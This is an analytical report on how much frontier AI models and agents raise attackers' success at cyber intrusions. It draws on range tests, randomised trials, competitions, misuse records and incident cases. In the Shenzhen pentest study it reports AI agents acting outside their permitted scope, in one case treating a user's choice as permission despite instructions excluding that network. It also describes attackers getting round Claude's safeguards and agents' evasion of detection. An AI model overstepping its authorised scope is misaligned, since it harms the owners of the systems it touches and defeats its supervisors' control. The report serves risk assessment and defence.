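Several features of the range made the task easier than it would be at a well-run company. No security team was monitoring the network. A built-in Windows protection was off because it worked poorly on the simulated machines, and the systems lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. The network was also small, with no cloud services, real users or old equipment, so the agents had fewer ways in but less to search. However, Zorz reports that a larger budget, better supporting software or a human guiding the agent could have improved the results.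 The institute calls its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", meaning they don't show the limit of what the models can do.

Because the safeguards were off in these tests, the results apply most directly to an attacker who has bypassed them or has an equally capable open-weight model. Thesis9 reports that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter safeguards than the version the institute tested, and that the company limits a more permissive version to approved security users.

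The goal was narrow too. An agent that controls the research section could presumably copy the company's research or shut its systems down, but nobody asked the models to do either, so the test doesn't measure the impact of an attack.

### The unintended foothold

The institute intended the agents to break through the network's outer machines before reaching anything inside, but a configuration error let the agents reach protected internal services from the start. Although they had no login, they effectively already had a foothold in the network.

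The Zero Energy result therefore doesn't show that these models can break into such a company from the internet. They might have done so without the error. The next version of the range will help settle the question by separately testing attacks that start outside the network and attacks that start from an existing foothold. For now, a threat model that uses the result should list the starting access as a network foothold, rather than the "none" that the original design would have allowed.

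If an agent always succeeds once it has a foothold in a network, an outsider's chance of success equals the chance of gaining that foothold, and making the agent better at moving around inside the network can't raise it. A firm that used to count on intruders getting lost inside its network now has more reason to stop them at the edge or detect them soon after they enter.

The foothold alone was evidently not enough to succeed. GPT-5.6 Sol presumably had it too, because the error was in the range itself. That model failed every time, even though it faced no security team and had its safeguards off.

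Compared with GPT-5.6 Sol, another available model with the same access, GPT-6.2 Astra provided an uplift of 100 percentage points in this range. The institute notes that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, different prompts or a larger allowance of tokens (the small units of text that a model processes), which would have narrowed the gap.

According to Zorz, the institute didn't measure how much the models could help a human attacker. A fair comparison would have skilled people attack Zero Energy from the same foothold with ordinary tools. They might also succeed every time, in which case the models wouldn't raise the chance of success per attempt.

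The models would probably still be far cheaper than a human expert. In its survey of attack costs, Google DeepMind assumed that a security expert earns $500,000 a year, or about $240 an hour. At that rate, GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost of $168 would pay for 42 minutes of work. An expert probably could not take over the research section that quickly in a network with no planted route. The $168 doesn't include the labour of setting up the agent or reflect the difficulty of getting a model with no safeguards, but an attacker can spread the set-up costs over many targets. The result is therefore better evidence that AI could make attacks cheaper and more numerous than evidence that it could make them more likely to succeed.

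The institute says its findings support OpenAI's "Critical" rating for the Astra models. In August, OpenAI could not rule that level out, and when it released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, it concluded that the model met it. NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) concludes more broadly that progress in AI has changed the risk calculation for every organisation. That seems right as advice to revisit old assumptions, but a particular organisation can't judge how far its own risk has risen from a test with one small network and no security team.

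### GPT-6 Astra against real products

A simulated network reflects its builders' ideas of what a company's network looks like. The security company Irregular, working with OpenAI, avoided part of that problem by testing GPT-6 Astra on real, current software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes FrontierCyber, a set of 226 challenges with no planted flaws. Each challenge gives the model a security objective that testers can verify, and Irregular sorts the challenges by expected difficulty.

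| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |
| All challenges | 34 of 226 (15%) | 86 of 226 (38%) |

The improvement is large, but the difficulty levels don't match how well the models perform. GPT-5.6 Sol did about equally well on Easy, Medium and Hard challenges, and GPT-6 Astra did better on Hard ones than on Medium ones. How hard a challenge looks to a human expert seems only loosely related to how hard it is for these models. These results conflict with the SaferAI estimates' assumption that an AI could reliably solve every task up to a given difficulty and nothing beyond it.

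During these tests, GPT-6 Astra found several previously unknown flaws in widely used products, including a database system and a mobile device. Irregular is reporting the flaws to the parties responsible. Unlike a solved exercise, these flaws matter outside the laboratory because real organisations run the same products. One of the flaws was in a common web browser, but the testers had switched off a layer of protection that would ordinarily have contained the damage.

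Irregular and the institute probably mean different things by "hardened". Irregular concluded that the model could not successfully attack "fully hardened targets", but in the institute's tests the same model solved a hardened network in all 11 of its completed runs. Irregular's challenges use individual products, some of which outside researchers have examined for years. The institute's network, Zero Energy, was new and made of many connected parts, and its builders could have overlooked a weakness in how the parts fitted together. OpenAI's Critical threshold also refers to "hardened" targets, so whether a model meets it depends partly on which meaning the assessor uses.

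### A test that starts from a researcher's account

AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* also had several leading models attack a test copy of the cloud platform the institute's researchers use, with no real data in it. The agent started with an ordinary researcher's account on a developer's machine and had to gain extra permissions, reach other researchers' data or steal login details. The exercise therefore represents an attack by a dishonest employee or by an outsider who has already taken over a researcher's account, and it doesn't cover how the outsider would do that.

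Over two weeks, the team used the models in three ways. A coding agent reviewed the platform's private source code, an autonomous agent probed the running system, and a security researcher directed a model while approving each of its actions. The code review produced the most warnings of serious flaws, but many were exaggerated or described flaws that were impossible to exploit. Experienced engineers had to sort through the warnings, so code review took the most human time, although it had looked like the easiest method at the start. An attacker would also need a copy of the source code, which the researcher's account may not provide.

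The autonomous agent and the researcher working with a model both found a serious misconfiguration that nobody had noticed. It let an ordinary user reach other people's work and data without those people doing anything. Exploiting it took five linked steps, and one model found the whole chain for less than £150. The team has since fixed it.

Someone with a researcher's account could have caused the same breach without AI if they had known about the misconfiguration. The institute's engineers thought routine review would probably have missed it, which suggests that the AI helped, but routine review is a weak baseline for what a determined attacker could find. To measure the uplift, the institute would have needed people to search from the same account with similar effort but without a model.

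Because the target was a copy of a working system, the exercise let the institute repair actual flaws, which most range tests can't do. The institute could also tell from the stated starting point which flaws an ordinary user could reach.

### Detection and active defenders

The cloud exercise also tested whether the platform's alarms would go off. A basic commercial alerting system missed everything the autonomous agent did. A more advanced one flagged some of the more aggressive behaviour, such as repeated attempts to use other credentials. The exercise didn't test whether anyone would act on an alert in time.

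Irregular's results suggest that the models are still comparatively weak at evading detection. In its suite of shorter exercises, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every attempt at simulated network attacks and at finding and exploiting flaws, but it scored 52% on evasion, almost the same as GPT-5.6 Sol's 51%. Evasion is one of the most important skills against an active defender, and the Zero Energy range gave the models little reason to use it. A model's progress in that range may therefore overstate its progress against a company with a good security team.

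Some range experiments include active defenders. In one series of 20, AI agents imitating five known hacking groups attacked two simulated networks that other AI agents were defending. Each of the ten attacks on the company network compromised between 2 and 12 machines. The results on the military network were sharply different, so an attacker's results against one defended network may be a poor predictor of its results against another. To measure how much the defenders helped, testers would also have to run the same attacks without them.

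An active defender would also make speed more important. Suppose a security team has a 10% chance each hour of noticing an intruder and shutting it out. A run as long as GPT-6 Astra's median of 42.6 hours would escape detection about 1% of the time, compared with 20% for GPT-6.2 Astra's median of 15.4 hours. Both models succeeded in every attempt at Zero Energy, but against this team the newer one would succeed almost 20 times as often. The real gap could be larger or smaller, since an agent trying to stay hidden would probably have to work more slowly.

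## Experiments that compare people with and without AI

A randomised controlled trial provides the human comparison group that the Zero Energy test lacked. Researchers give all participants the same target, starting access and time limit, then randomly choose who may use an AI. Because only the availability of AI differs, a trial measures marginal uplift more directly than any other method.

Random assignment matters because people who choose to use AI differ from people who don't. They may be more skilled or more motivated, and either could raise their scores. Random assignment balances such traits across both groups, including traits nobody thought to measure, apart from chance differences. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) points out that without it, an organisation whose results improve after it adopts AI may have improved because of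 other changes at the same time.

A trial can still go wrong after participants have been randomly assigned to groups. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 researchers who had run or were running uplift trials. One expected more cheating than in a drug trial, where patients in the control group usually can't get the drug, whereas anyone with an internet connection can open a chatbot. Another, who was designing a cybersecurity trial, noticed that the same model refused more requests after an update. If a model changes halfway through a three-month study, the early and late participants have in effect used different tools. Researchers can reduce these problems by monitoring the control group's computers and keeping the same version of the model throughout.

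### RAND's trial with 157 people

The UK AI Security Institute commissioned RAND to find out how much AI helps non-expert attackers. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, which ran from September 2025 to January 2026. The 157 participants ranged from novices to technical people, some of whom had a cybersecurity background. They worked on challenges in network operations, breaking into operating systems, and finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. RAND gave only half of them access to AI. The models included OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

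The main measure was whether participants could complete three attack chains from start to finish. On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among technical participants. Nearly everyone failed the harder chains, with or without AI. The uplift estimates were generally not statistically significant.

By convention, a gap between two groups is statistically significant if a gap at least that large would occur less than 5% of the time when AI has no effect. A gap that fails this test is compatible with no effect, but it may also be compatible with a large one, so it does not show that AI made no difference. In an invented example, 15 of 50 novices succeed without AI and 24 of 50 succeed with it. The gain is 18 points, but the 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of true effects that fit the data reasonably well) runs from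 about −1 to 37 points. That trial could not rule out that AI does nothing, or that it doubles a novice's chance of success.

More participants would narrow the range. Researchers need about 110 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true rise from 30% to 48%, and about 1,560 in each group to have the same chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 55%. RAND divided 157 people by skill and then by access to AI, so it had little chance of confirming a real 5-point gain. Most uplift trials have this problem, since the median study that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their interviewees had 110 participants.

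On the harder chains, however, the lack of uplift is informative. If 78 people with AI attempt a chain and all fail, the true success rate for people like them is unlikely to be above 4%. RAND's participants did almost as badly, so a large uplift on those chains is very unlikely for that mix of people, models and time.

RAND also found that novices gained most from AI on the first questions in a chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, meaning that the AI gave people some basic skills, or enough motivation to carry on, but didn't boost every later step equally. If that pattern is real, chatbots of this kind may have increased the number of people who attempt an attack (the first number in the SaferAI formula) more than each attacker's chance of finishing one (the third).

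Novices who completed a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI, and technical participants 1.4 times faster, though these differences were also statistically insignificant. The speeds should be read with extra caution because they cover only the people who finished, who were not selected at random. If AI helped some slower people finish, including them would lower the AI group's average speed and hide part of the benefit.

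Half of the participants with AI were refused at least once, and 40% of those needed three or more follow-up requests to make progress. The trial therefore tested models with their safeguards on, and someone with an equally capable unrestricted model might have gained more.

Researchers disagree about whether trials like this should aim for a significant result. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends a significance threshold ten times stricter than usual for new causal claims, along with estimates of effect size. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) argues nearly the opposite, that a good uplift study should describe how AI changes what people do, because regulators and designers aren't looking for a single yes-or-no answer. But some decisions are close to yes or no. A company that has promised stronger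 safeguards once a model gives "significant" uplift can't apply that rule using only a description. In RAND's case, though, the descriptive findings about onboarding and refusals are arguably more useful than the completion rates, which were too imprecise to support many conclusions.

### RAND's retest with AI agents

A month after publishing the trial, RAND published a retest of the same challenges, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026). The attacker was Claude Code, Anthropic's software for running its models as agents, with the models Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. It solved every challenge in under an hour, and using the models cost less than $20 in total. The prompts contained no meaningful security knowledge, and the researchers did little beyond dealing with stalled processes. In the trial, people had eight hours and chatbots from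 August 2025, and almost none finished the harder challenges.

By April 2026, when RAND assessed the newer tools, AI had put the trial's difficult challenges within a novice's reach. Someone who had read only the trial might have concluded that such attacks were still too hard for novices, even with AI. The trial's measurements are still sound, because they describe what 2025 chatbots added to the work of particular people. The retest didn't measure that again, since it had no human participants or control group.

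The trial's control group provides the baseline that the retest lacks. Hardly anyone without AI completed the harder chains, so the uplift on those chains approaches 100 percentage points for a novice who can install and start the agent. However, RAND's researchers started the agent themselves, and some novices would struggle to install it. Sperisen and colleagues expect this obstacle to shrink quickly, partly because a chatbot can talk people through the installation.

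RAND changed both the models and the way people used them, so the retest can't show how much each contributed. With a chatbot, a novice has to understand the advice, type the commands and decide what to do when one fails. An agent does all of this itself. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices with AI did much better on computer-based biology tasks than novices with only the internet, but the models working alone often did better still, which suggests that the novice can limit what the model achieves. Researchers could separate the two causes in cybersecurity by running the 2025 models as agents and giving people the 2026 models as chatbots.

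Sperisen and colleagues also saw one model use progress that another model had left on the target, which saved it time and money. This matters to defenders because an intrusion that is only partly cleaned up can help the next intruder. It also means that at least one of the solutions was not achieved independently.

Sperisen and colleagues infer from these results that unskilled people will be able to exploit many unpatched systems very soon, if they can't already. Such attackers used to depend on ready-made code from someone more skilled, but an agent can now write the code for them. The inference is reasonable for unmonitored systems, but the challenges had no active defenders, which RAND wants future tests to include.

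### Experienced testers with an agent

A penetration test is an authorised attack on an organisation's systems to find weaknesses before criminals do. For *Beyond Automation*, a November 2026 study from Shenzhen, Yu, Zhang and colleagues recruited 40 people with penetration testing experience and grouped them into 20 pairs. The members of each pair had similar records as penetration testers and, where possible, similar experience with AI. The researchers then randomly chose which member of each pair could use AI. Matching people before assigning them at random is a sensible design for a small study, because with only 20 people in each group, random assignment alone could easily have put most of the experts in one group.

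Each participant had eight hours, an identical attack computer and a separate copy of the same target network. They knew one address and which parts of the network they had permission to test. The AI group used Claude Code with a Chinese model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which the researchers picked partly because it seldom refused authorised work. Refusals were therefore a much smaller factor than in RAND's trial. The researchers recorded everyone's screens and also ran the same agent once without human help.

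Experts checked every reported weakness against the evidence and gave the valid ones between 1 and 8 points for severity.

| Measure | People with AI | People without AI | Agent alone (one run) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 65.95 | 26.75 | 76 |
| Median score | 56.5 | 13 | – |
| Highest score | 135 | 158 | – |
| Mean number of valid findings | 15.3 | 5.6 | 22 |
| Gained a first foothold | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 | Yes |
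| Valid finding on an internal machine | 13 of 20 | 3 of 20 | No |
| Took at least one out-of-scope action | 15 of 20 | 2 of 20 | Yes |

In 18 of the 20 pairs, the person with AI had both the higher score and more findings. If AI made no difference, each pair would be like a coin toss, and a split at least that lopsided would occur about once in 2,500 such experiments. The effect was large and appeared in almost every pair, so a study with a quarter of RAND's participants could get a clearly significant result. The AI cost roughly $7.50 per participant, about 5% of each participant's fee.

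People with AI averaged 9.4 findings in the two most serious categories, compared with 4.1 for people without it, and findings in those categories account for 78% of the gap in mean scores. Human skill still mattered. The best score belonged to someone working without AI, and the human-only group found 16 weaknesses that nobody with AI reported, 11 of them in the two most serious categories.

### Where in the attack the uplift appeared

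All 40 participants got a foothold in the network's outer zone, the part that faces the internet, so AI did not raise the success rate at that step. At the next step, getting from the outer zone into the internal networks, 65% succeeded with AI and 15% without it. That is a gain of 50 percentage points, though with such small groups anything from about 25 to 75 points would fit the data.

Once inside, the two groups again had similar results. The 13 people with AI who got in had findings on an average of 7.8 machines or services, compared with 8 for the 3 people without AI. Those three were probably among the most capable in their group, so AI most likely helped many ordinary testers get in when otherwise only the best could have. That would make getting in a bottleneck, in the sense used in earlier sections, that AI eased.

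A threat model that recorded only "AI raises the chance of reaching internal systems from 15% to 65%" would omit this information. For an organisation with the same weak points, a modest improvement to the outer zone would add little protection against AI-assisted attackers if everyone still got through it. A barrier between that zone and the internal networks would add much more. Because every participant entered the outer zone, the experiment could not show whether AI improves the chance of initial entry. On a better protected network, AI might have helped at that step too.

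The attacks with AI were also similar to one another. Of the 13 people who reached the internal networks with AI, 12 used the same entry point. Two of the three who got in without AI used a different route that nobody with AI used successfully. Closing the common entry point might have stopped most of the AI-assisted intrusions in this network, at least until the agents found another way in.

### What the people added to the agent

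The agent working alone scored 76, more than the average for people with AI and almost three times the average for people without it. But it never reached the internal networks, because it kept exploring one application in the outer zone, where it found many valid weaknesses that did not help it get further. Yu and colleagues conclude that people and AI together can make progress that is difficult for either alone.

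The records of participants' actions partly support this. All 20 participants handed the whole task to the agent at the start, but together they intervened 1,131 times, most often to tell it what to do next. When the agent told one participant that it had run out of options, the participant asked for a wider search and got into the internal networks. Another accepted a similar assessment and stopped. Two participants used about the same amount of computing, but one intervened 83 times and scored 135, while the other intervened 14 times and scored 12.

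The comparison with the solo agent is much weaker than the comparison between the two groups of people, because it rests on a single run. Even if the agent alone had the same 65% chance of getting inside as the people using it, a single run would fail 35% of the time. No one randomly assigned participants to intervene often, and skilled testers may both intervene more and score higher for other reasons. The result is also specific to one model, whereas OpenAI's Astra models needed no human guidance in the Zero Energy tests.

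Whether delegating work to an AI helps may depend on the user's expertise. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) found that experts gave their AI richer technical detail and got better results, while novices wrote poor prompts and sometimes repeated a question hoping for a better answer. In RAND's retest, however, simple prompts were enough. These findings could both hold if expert direction matters most on tasks near the limit of what an agent can do. In that case, expert direction would become less valuable for a given task as agents improve.

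### Actions outside the permitted scope

Fifteen of the 20 people with AI took or allowed at least one action against a machine or network they had no permission to test, compared with 2 of the 20 people without AI. The group with AI had 505 such actions in total and the group without AI had 8, but four people accounted for 87% of the 505, so the number of people is the better measure. Excluding those four and their partners in the other group, the counts are 11 of 16 with AI and 2 of 16 without.

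In one case, a participant asked the agent to check two permitted networks, and it also found and tested a third without being asked. In another, the agent proposed an out-of-scope network among several options, and the participant chose it. The agent then treated that choice as permission, even after identifying that the original instructions excluded the network.

This finding adds little to a threat model for ransomware, because a criminal has no permitted scope to exceed. It matters more for an organisation that runs such an agent itself. People supervised the agent throughout, but this didn't prevent the out-of-scope actions. Yu and colleagues therefore recommend technical limits on which machines an agent can contact.

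Working testers also report that AI strays outside the scope or safety limits of a test. Yu and colleagues surveyed 167 people with penetration-testing experience, 159 of whom had used AI for testing in the past year. Among the 60 who mainly give an AI a goal and let it plan the steps, 43% listed this among their most frequent problems, compared with 6% of those who use AI only for small pieces of work. Even if AI could do the entire job, 85% of respondents said they would keep a person involved, most often to control risk. The respondents were volunteers, almost all apparently in mainland China, so the percentages may not hold for other testers.

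### Competition results without random assignment

The *AI-Augmented vs Human-Only Cybersecurity Performance Benchmark Report*, from the security-training company Hack The Box, covers a 72-hour competition in November 2025 that had far more participants than either experiment. In the competition, 120 teams using AI agents under human supervision and 958 human-only teams attempted at least one of 36 challenges. Of these, 87 AI teams (about 73%) and 441 human-only teams (46%) solved at least one. The report's headline figure is that AI teams solved challenges at 3.2 times the human-only rate.

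Hack The Box calls this the largest "controlled comparison" of its kind. Teams had the same challenges and time limit, but chose for themselves whether to use AI. Even if AI had no effect, the AI teams would solve more challenges if strong teams were more likely to choose it. For example, suppose strong teams solve 40% of challenges and weak teams solve 10%. If half of the AI teams are strong but only a tenth of the human-only teams are, the AI teams will average 25%, nearly double the human-only teams' 13%.

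There is some evidence that strong teams choose AI more often. Hack The Box's *The AI-Accelerated Cyber Team* reports that in the company's 2026 competition for business teams, 17 of the top 25 teams included accounts held by AI agents, compared with only 33 of the top 100. The company accepts that this doesn't prove the agents caused the better results. Pogorelec (2026), in *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team*, says the people who least needed help were the ones who brought it. Either self-selection or useful agents could produce this pattern, so telling them apart requires assigning AI access at random.

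There could also be a bias in the other direction, because competitors who enter as humans may use AI without disclosing it, which would shrink the measured gap. CyLab Academy's *Skill or Shortcut*, about a different competition, describes challenges being solved faster than in earlier years and gives AI as the most plausible main reason. Nobody knows how large either bias was in the Hack The Box data, so they may not cancel out.

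The 3.2 figure also depends on how the company calculated it. For each challenge, it divided the AI teams' solve rate by the human-only teams' rate, then averaged the ratios. This gives a rarely solved challenge as much weight as one that many teams solved. For example, if the solve rates are 40% and 20% on one challenge and 5% and 1% on another, the average ratio is 3.5, although the AI teams' overall solve rate is only 2.1 times as high. Among teams that solved at least one challenge, Hack The Box reports solve rates of 27% for AI teams and 16% for human-only teams, a ratio of 1.7.

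Among the top 5% of teams, the AI teams' solve rate was also about 1.7 times that of the human-only teams, but they were roughly four times as fast. IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) reports that weaker AI teams were 12.5% slower than comparable human-only teams and often got stuck in unproductive loops. These breakdowns by rank may not compare teams of equal skill, because a team's rank depends on how many challenges it solved. If AI lifts a mediocre team into the top 5%, the comparison counts it as an elite team.

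The best human-only team solved all 36 challenges and the best AI team solved 32. That fits with the top individual score in the Shenzhen study, but the group sizes weaken the evidence, because the best of 958 human-only teams would tend to beat the best of 120 AI teams even if the two groups were equally good. Hack The Box sells training for both people and AI agents, and its report recommends that security chiefs invest in both, so its methods need a close look, though this is no reason to discard its data. The competition shows that teams using AI did better under time pressure, but it can't show how much AI improved a given team's performance.

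### How far the results carry, and for how long

All of these studies used volunteers in place of criminals. The volunteers had a few hours or days, while a ransomware gang can spend weeks on a target, buy a stolen password or ask a more skilled partner for help. They also faced no risk of arrest. Paskov and colleagues' interviewees regard the use of volunteers as unavoidable, since researchers can't recruit the people they most want to study. With more time, unaided criminals might catch up with AI-assisted ones, which would reduce the uplift, or AI-assisted criminals might run many more attacks, which would increase it.

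Each experiment also tests only a few routes to harm. One interviewee warned that finding no uplift on one route doesn't rule it out on the others. Positive results call for the same caution, because Yu and colleagues used one network and one model, and a different network might have had its bottleneck somewhere else. Participants also know whether they have AI, so part of any gain may come from confidence. This matters less for a threat model than it would in a drug trial, because real attackers also know whether they are using AI.

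The most serious limitation of RAND's trial is the age of its chatbots, which date from August 2025. RAND published the results at the end of May 2026. The UK AI Security Institute measures the length of the cyber tasks a model can complete with 80% reliability, based on how long a human expert would need. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports the institute's February 2026 estimate that this length had been doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, it would have roughly quadrupled between the date of the chatbots and the publication of the results. The estimate is for models working alone, not for how much they help people, but it makes the outcome of the retest less surprising.

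The same sequence has already occurred in biology. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* describes a laboratory trial with 153 people in which 5.2% of those with AI and 6.6% of those with only the internet completed the work. The difference was not statistically significant. In November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and other researchers from SecureBio and RAND reviewed the transcripts for *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* and found that the 2025 models had often given wrong advice. Models from 2026 gave more accurate advice. A null result is therefore poor evidence that models released a year later are harmless.

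Researchers can keep a trial's findings current for longer by reusing the control group's results and repeating only the AI half with each new model, because unaided people improve much more slowly than models do. RAND's retest makes roughly this possible. However, new recruits may differ from the old control group in ways that a new random assignment would have evened out. The old baseline also describes fewer attackers as AI spreads into ordinary tools. In the Shenzhen survey, 95% of the testers had used AI in their work within the past year, and only 9% of those relied mainly on a chatbot. For people like them, a trial of the next model would need a control group that already has an AI agent.

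## Records of misuse and reports of real intrusions

Records of misuse cover people who meant to break into something, unlike the volunteers in a trial. Analysts can learn from these records what attackers used AI for and sometimes what harm followed, but they have to infer how much the AI added because nobody assigned the attackers at random to work with or without it.

### What 832 banned accounts used AI for

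Guru and colleagues studied 832 accounts that Anthropic banned between March 2025 and March 2026, selecting those with enough detail to classify. They identified 13,873 separate actions, which matched 482 techniques and sub-techniques in the ATT&CK catalogue.

| Use of AI | Share of accounts |
|---|---|
| Writing malware | 67% |
| Disguising malicious files or code | 65% |
| Collecting data from a compromised machine | 56% |
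| Weakening security software | 55% |
| Moving between machines inside a network | 6% |

Most of the banned users used AI to prepare an attack, and few used it to move around a network they had already entered. Yet in the Shenzhen experiment, AI helped most with getting from the outer zone into the internal networks. The counts could mean that most of the banned users never got inside a network, that the model refused to help them there, or that those who got that far didn't need help.

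Guru and colleagues also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100. Up to 35 points were for the actor's profile, including intent, skill and efforts to avoid detection. Up to 35 were for the model's contribution, meaning how far it could enable the requested harm and how easily the user could automate the work. Up to 30 were for actual or potential impact.

Risk formulas traditionally multiply their factors, so a zero for any of them makes the total zero. Guru and colleagues added them instead, because they wanted to catch cases where one factor is missing. For example, a curious beginner might get an AI to produce a working self-spreading attack without meaning any harm. With 0 points for the actor, 30 for the model and 20 for impact, the case scores 50, whereas multiplication would give 0. They acknowledge that, as a result, the score doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed.

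It doesn't measure marginal uplift either. It scores the model's contribution without a baseline, so a program that any criminal can download could get the same score as one the user couldn't have obtained elsewhere.

The share of accounts with at least a medium score rose from 33% in the first half of the study to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues think attackers are moving towards riskier activities, but say better detection may have contributed. Better detection could explain the whole rise. Suppose 1,000 low-risk and 500 riskier users misuse a model in each half-year. If the company catches 10% of both groups, 33% of the accounts it bans are riskier. If it then catches 25% of the riskier group and still 10% of the low-risk group, the riskier share rises to 56% without any change in attackers' behaviour.

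Skill correlated only weakly (0.28) with the rest of the score, which suggests that risky use isn't confined to experts. However, Claude graded each person's skill from their prompts and use of tools, so an expert who hands a whole task to an agent in one plain sentence may look like a beginner.

### Faster attacks and new kinds of attack

*Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, argues that AI has so far made attackers more efficient without giving them fundamentally new methods. It cites the security firm CrowdStrike's count that attacks by adversaries using AI rose 89% from 2024 to 2025. Most of those attacks relied on existing techniques.

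Efficiency gains can still give attackers a large uplift. CSIS also cites a Microsoft finding that people are 4.5 times as likely to click on an AI-written phishing email as on a traditional one. If 2% of a firm's staff would click on the traditional email, 9% would click on the AI-written one, with no change in method. The argument about innovation therefore matters mainly for whether defenders need new kinds of defence, and much less for how many attacks they should expect.

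The same analysis reports that 82% of intrusions detected in 2025 involved no malware, and many attackers logged in with stolen passwords. Using AI for malware, the most common use among the banned accounts, may therefore matter for only a minority of intrusions.

CSIS expects groups with moderate resources, such as the ransomware group Akira and North Korean state hackers, to gain the most from AI, because they know enough to check its output but used to lack the staff for large operations. CSIS considers a breach of nine Mexican government agencies in 2025 and 2026 more representative of AI-assisted attacks than the AI-run espionage campaign. In the Mexican breach, one capable operator used Claude Code and ChatGPT to examine hundreds of servers and refine attacks quickly, but still directed every stage. Without AI, an equally skilled operator might have done parts of this, but probably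 against fewer agencies in the same time.

CSIS also called autonomous attacks "largely aspirational", in an analysis written after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026. In September, Google had still not seen an attack that was autonomous from start to finish, according to eSecurity Planet's *Google Warns Hackers Are Turning AI Agents Into Attack Tools*. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) reports that Google had seen one by 16 November. The attackers' system monitored security updates to widely used software, worked out which flaws the updates fixed, and attacked automatically. Data on the attackers' server suggested that the targets were French media, entertainment and education websites.

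The people who built the system and supplied its access to AI models are still the threat actor. A skilled person can also work out from an update what flaw it fixes, but the system does this continuously, an advantage that matters most in the days before website owners install the update. Google's analysts also found that such tools leave conspicuous traces, so defenders who look for them may have a good chance of detecting the tools.

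It is less clear whether AI is producing new attacks. Google has identified an attacker with a zero-day exploit that Google believes AI helped to develop. Otto also reports that Google counted 22 exploited zero-days in August 2026, compared with an average of 8 a month in 2025. AI improved over the same period, but the count doesn't separate flaws attackers found with AI from those they found without it.

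Government reports from November support CSIS on methods but contradict it on autonomy. The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026) describes five attacks with AI agents, four of them successful. Two of the four breached critical infrastructure operators but caused no major disruption. Italy's response team saw agents break into large numbers of systems within hours. The UK's NCSC reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, mostly through familiar weaknesses such as exposed passwords and systems that require no login. It thinks these attacks differ from earlier ones in their speed, persistence and low cost.

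The public database *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026) lists 289 reported attacks from January 2023 to 17 November 2026 in which someone states or credibly suspects that the attackers used AI. It records whether the AI assisted a person or carried out part of the attack itself.

| Year | Reported attacks | AI did attack work |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 27 | 0 |
| 2025 | 80 | 13 (16%) |
| 2026, to 17 November | 177 | 79 (45%) |

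The change is too large to dismiss, but publicity affects the figures in both columns. Investigators who know about AI agents are more likely to look for them, and journalists are more likely to report an attack that involves one. About 70% of the entries also have only one independent publisher as a source, so a mistake by one company or newspaper could easily go uncorrected.

### Four cases as threat models

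Individual cases give more detail on the attacker's access and what the AI did. The table lists the main components for four of them.

| Component | Espionage campaign, 2025 | Firewall campaign, 2026 | Internet provider, 2026 | Test incidents, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Account comes from | Anthropic | Amazon | Microsoft | Anthropic |
| Threat actor | Probably a Chinese state-sponsored group | A Russian-speaking person or small group, probably after money | Not identified | No one with harmful intent |
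| Exposed weakness | Flaws in public-facing systems, and login details stored inside | Login pages open to the internet, weak passwords, no second login check | A custom web application and the servers connected to it | Mostly weak passwords and services without a login |
| Starting access | None | None | Control of one server when the recovered record begins | An internet connection, left open by mistake |
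| Other prerequisites | Access to Claude, and software connecting it to hacking tools | At least two commercial AI services and free hacking tools | An AI platform for penetration tests | Instructions to attack a fictional target, with cyber safeguards off |
| AI's share of the work | Most steps; people set the strategy and directed the final removal of data | Planning and writing tools; people ran the operation | Unknown | All of it |
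| Known harm | Break-ins at a few of about 30 targets | Over 600 devices entered; all network logins stolen at several organisations | Access to subscribers' names, addresses and phone numbers | Stolen data and login details, some deleted records |

### The espionage campaign and its critics

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributed the campaign with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. In Guru and colleagues' later account, the group connected Claude Code to freely available penetration-testing tools. The agent mapped the targets' systems, broke in, collected login details and used them to reach further machines. It also packaged tens of thousands of internal records for removal.

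Critics objected that Anthropic had published none of the technical evidence that security firms usually share, such as code samples, recordings of network traffic, or the attackers' internet addresses. Some asked why Chinese state hackers would use an American company's monitored service when they could use Chinese models. Others thought Anthropic was presenting a failure of its safeguards as a success.

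The missing evidence is the most serious of these problems, because outsiders can't use the report to check who the attackers were or how much of the work the AI did. The choice of model is odd but hardly decisive, since the group may have cared more about capability than secrecy. The safeguards did fail at first, and Anthropic accepts in its account that the group got round them. Later reports from Google and several governments make it much more plausible that an AI can run most of an intrusion, but they don't confirm the details of this campaign.

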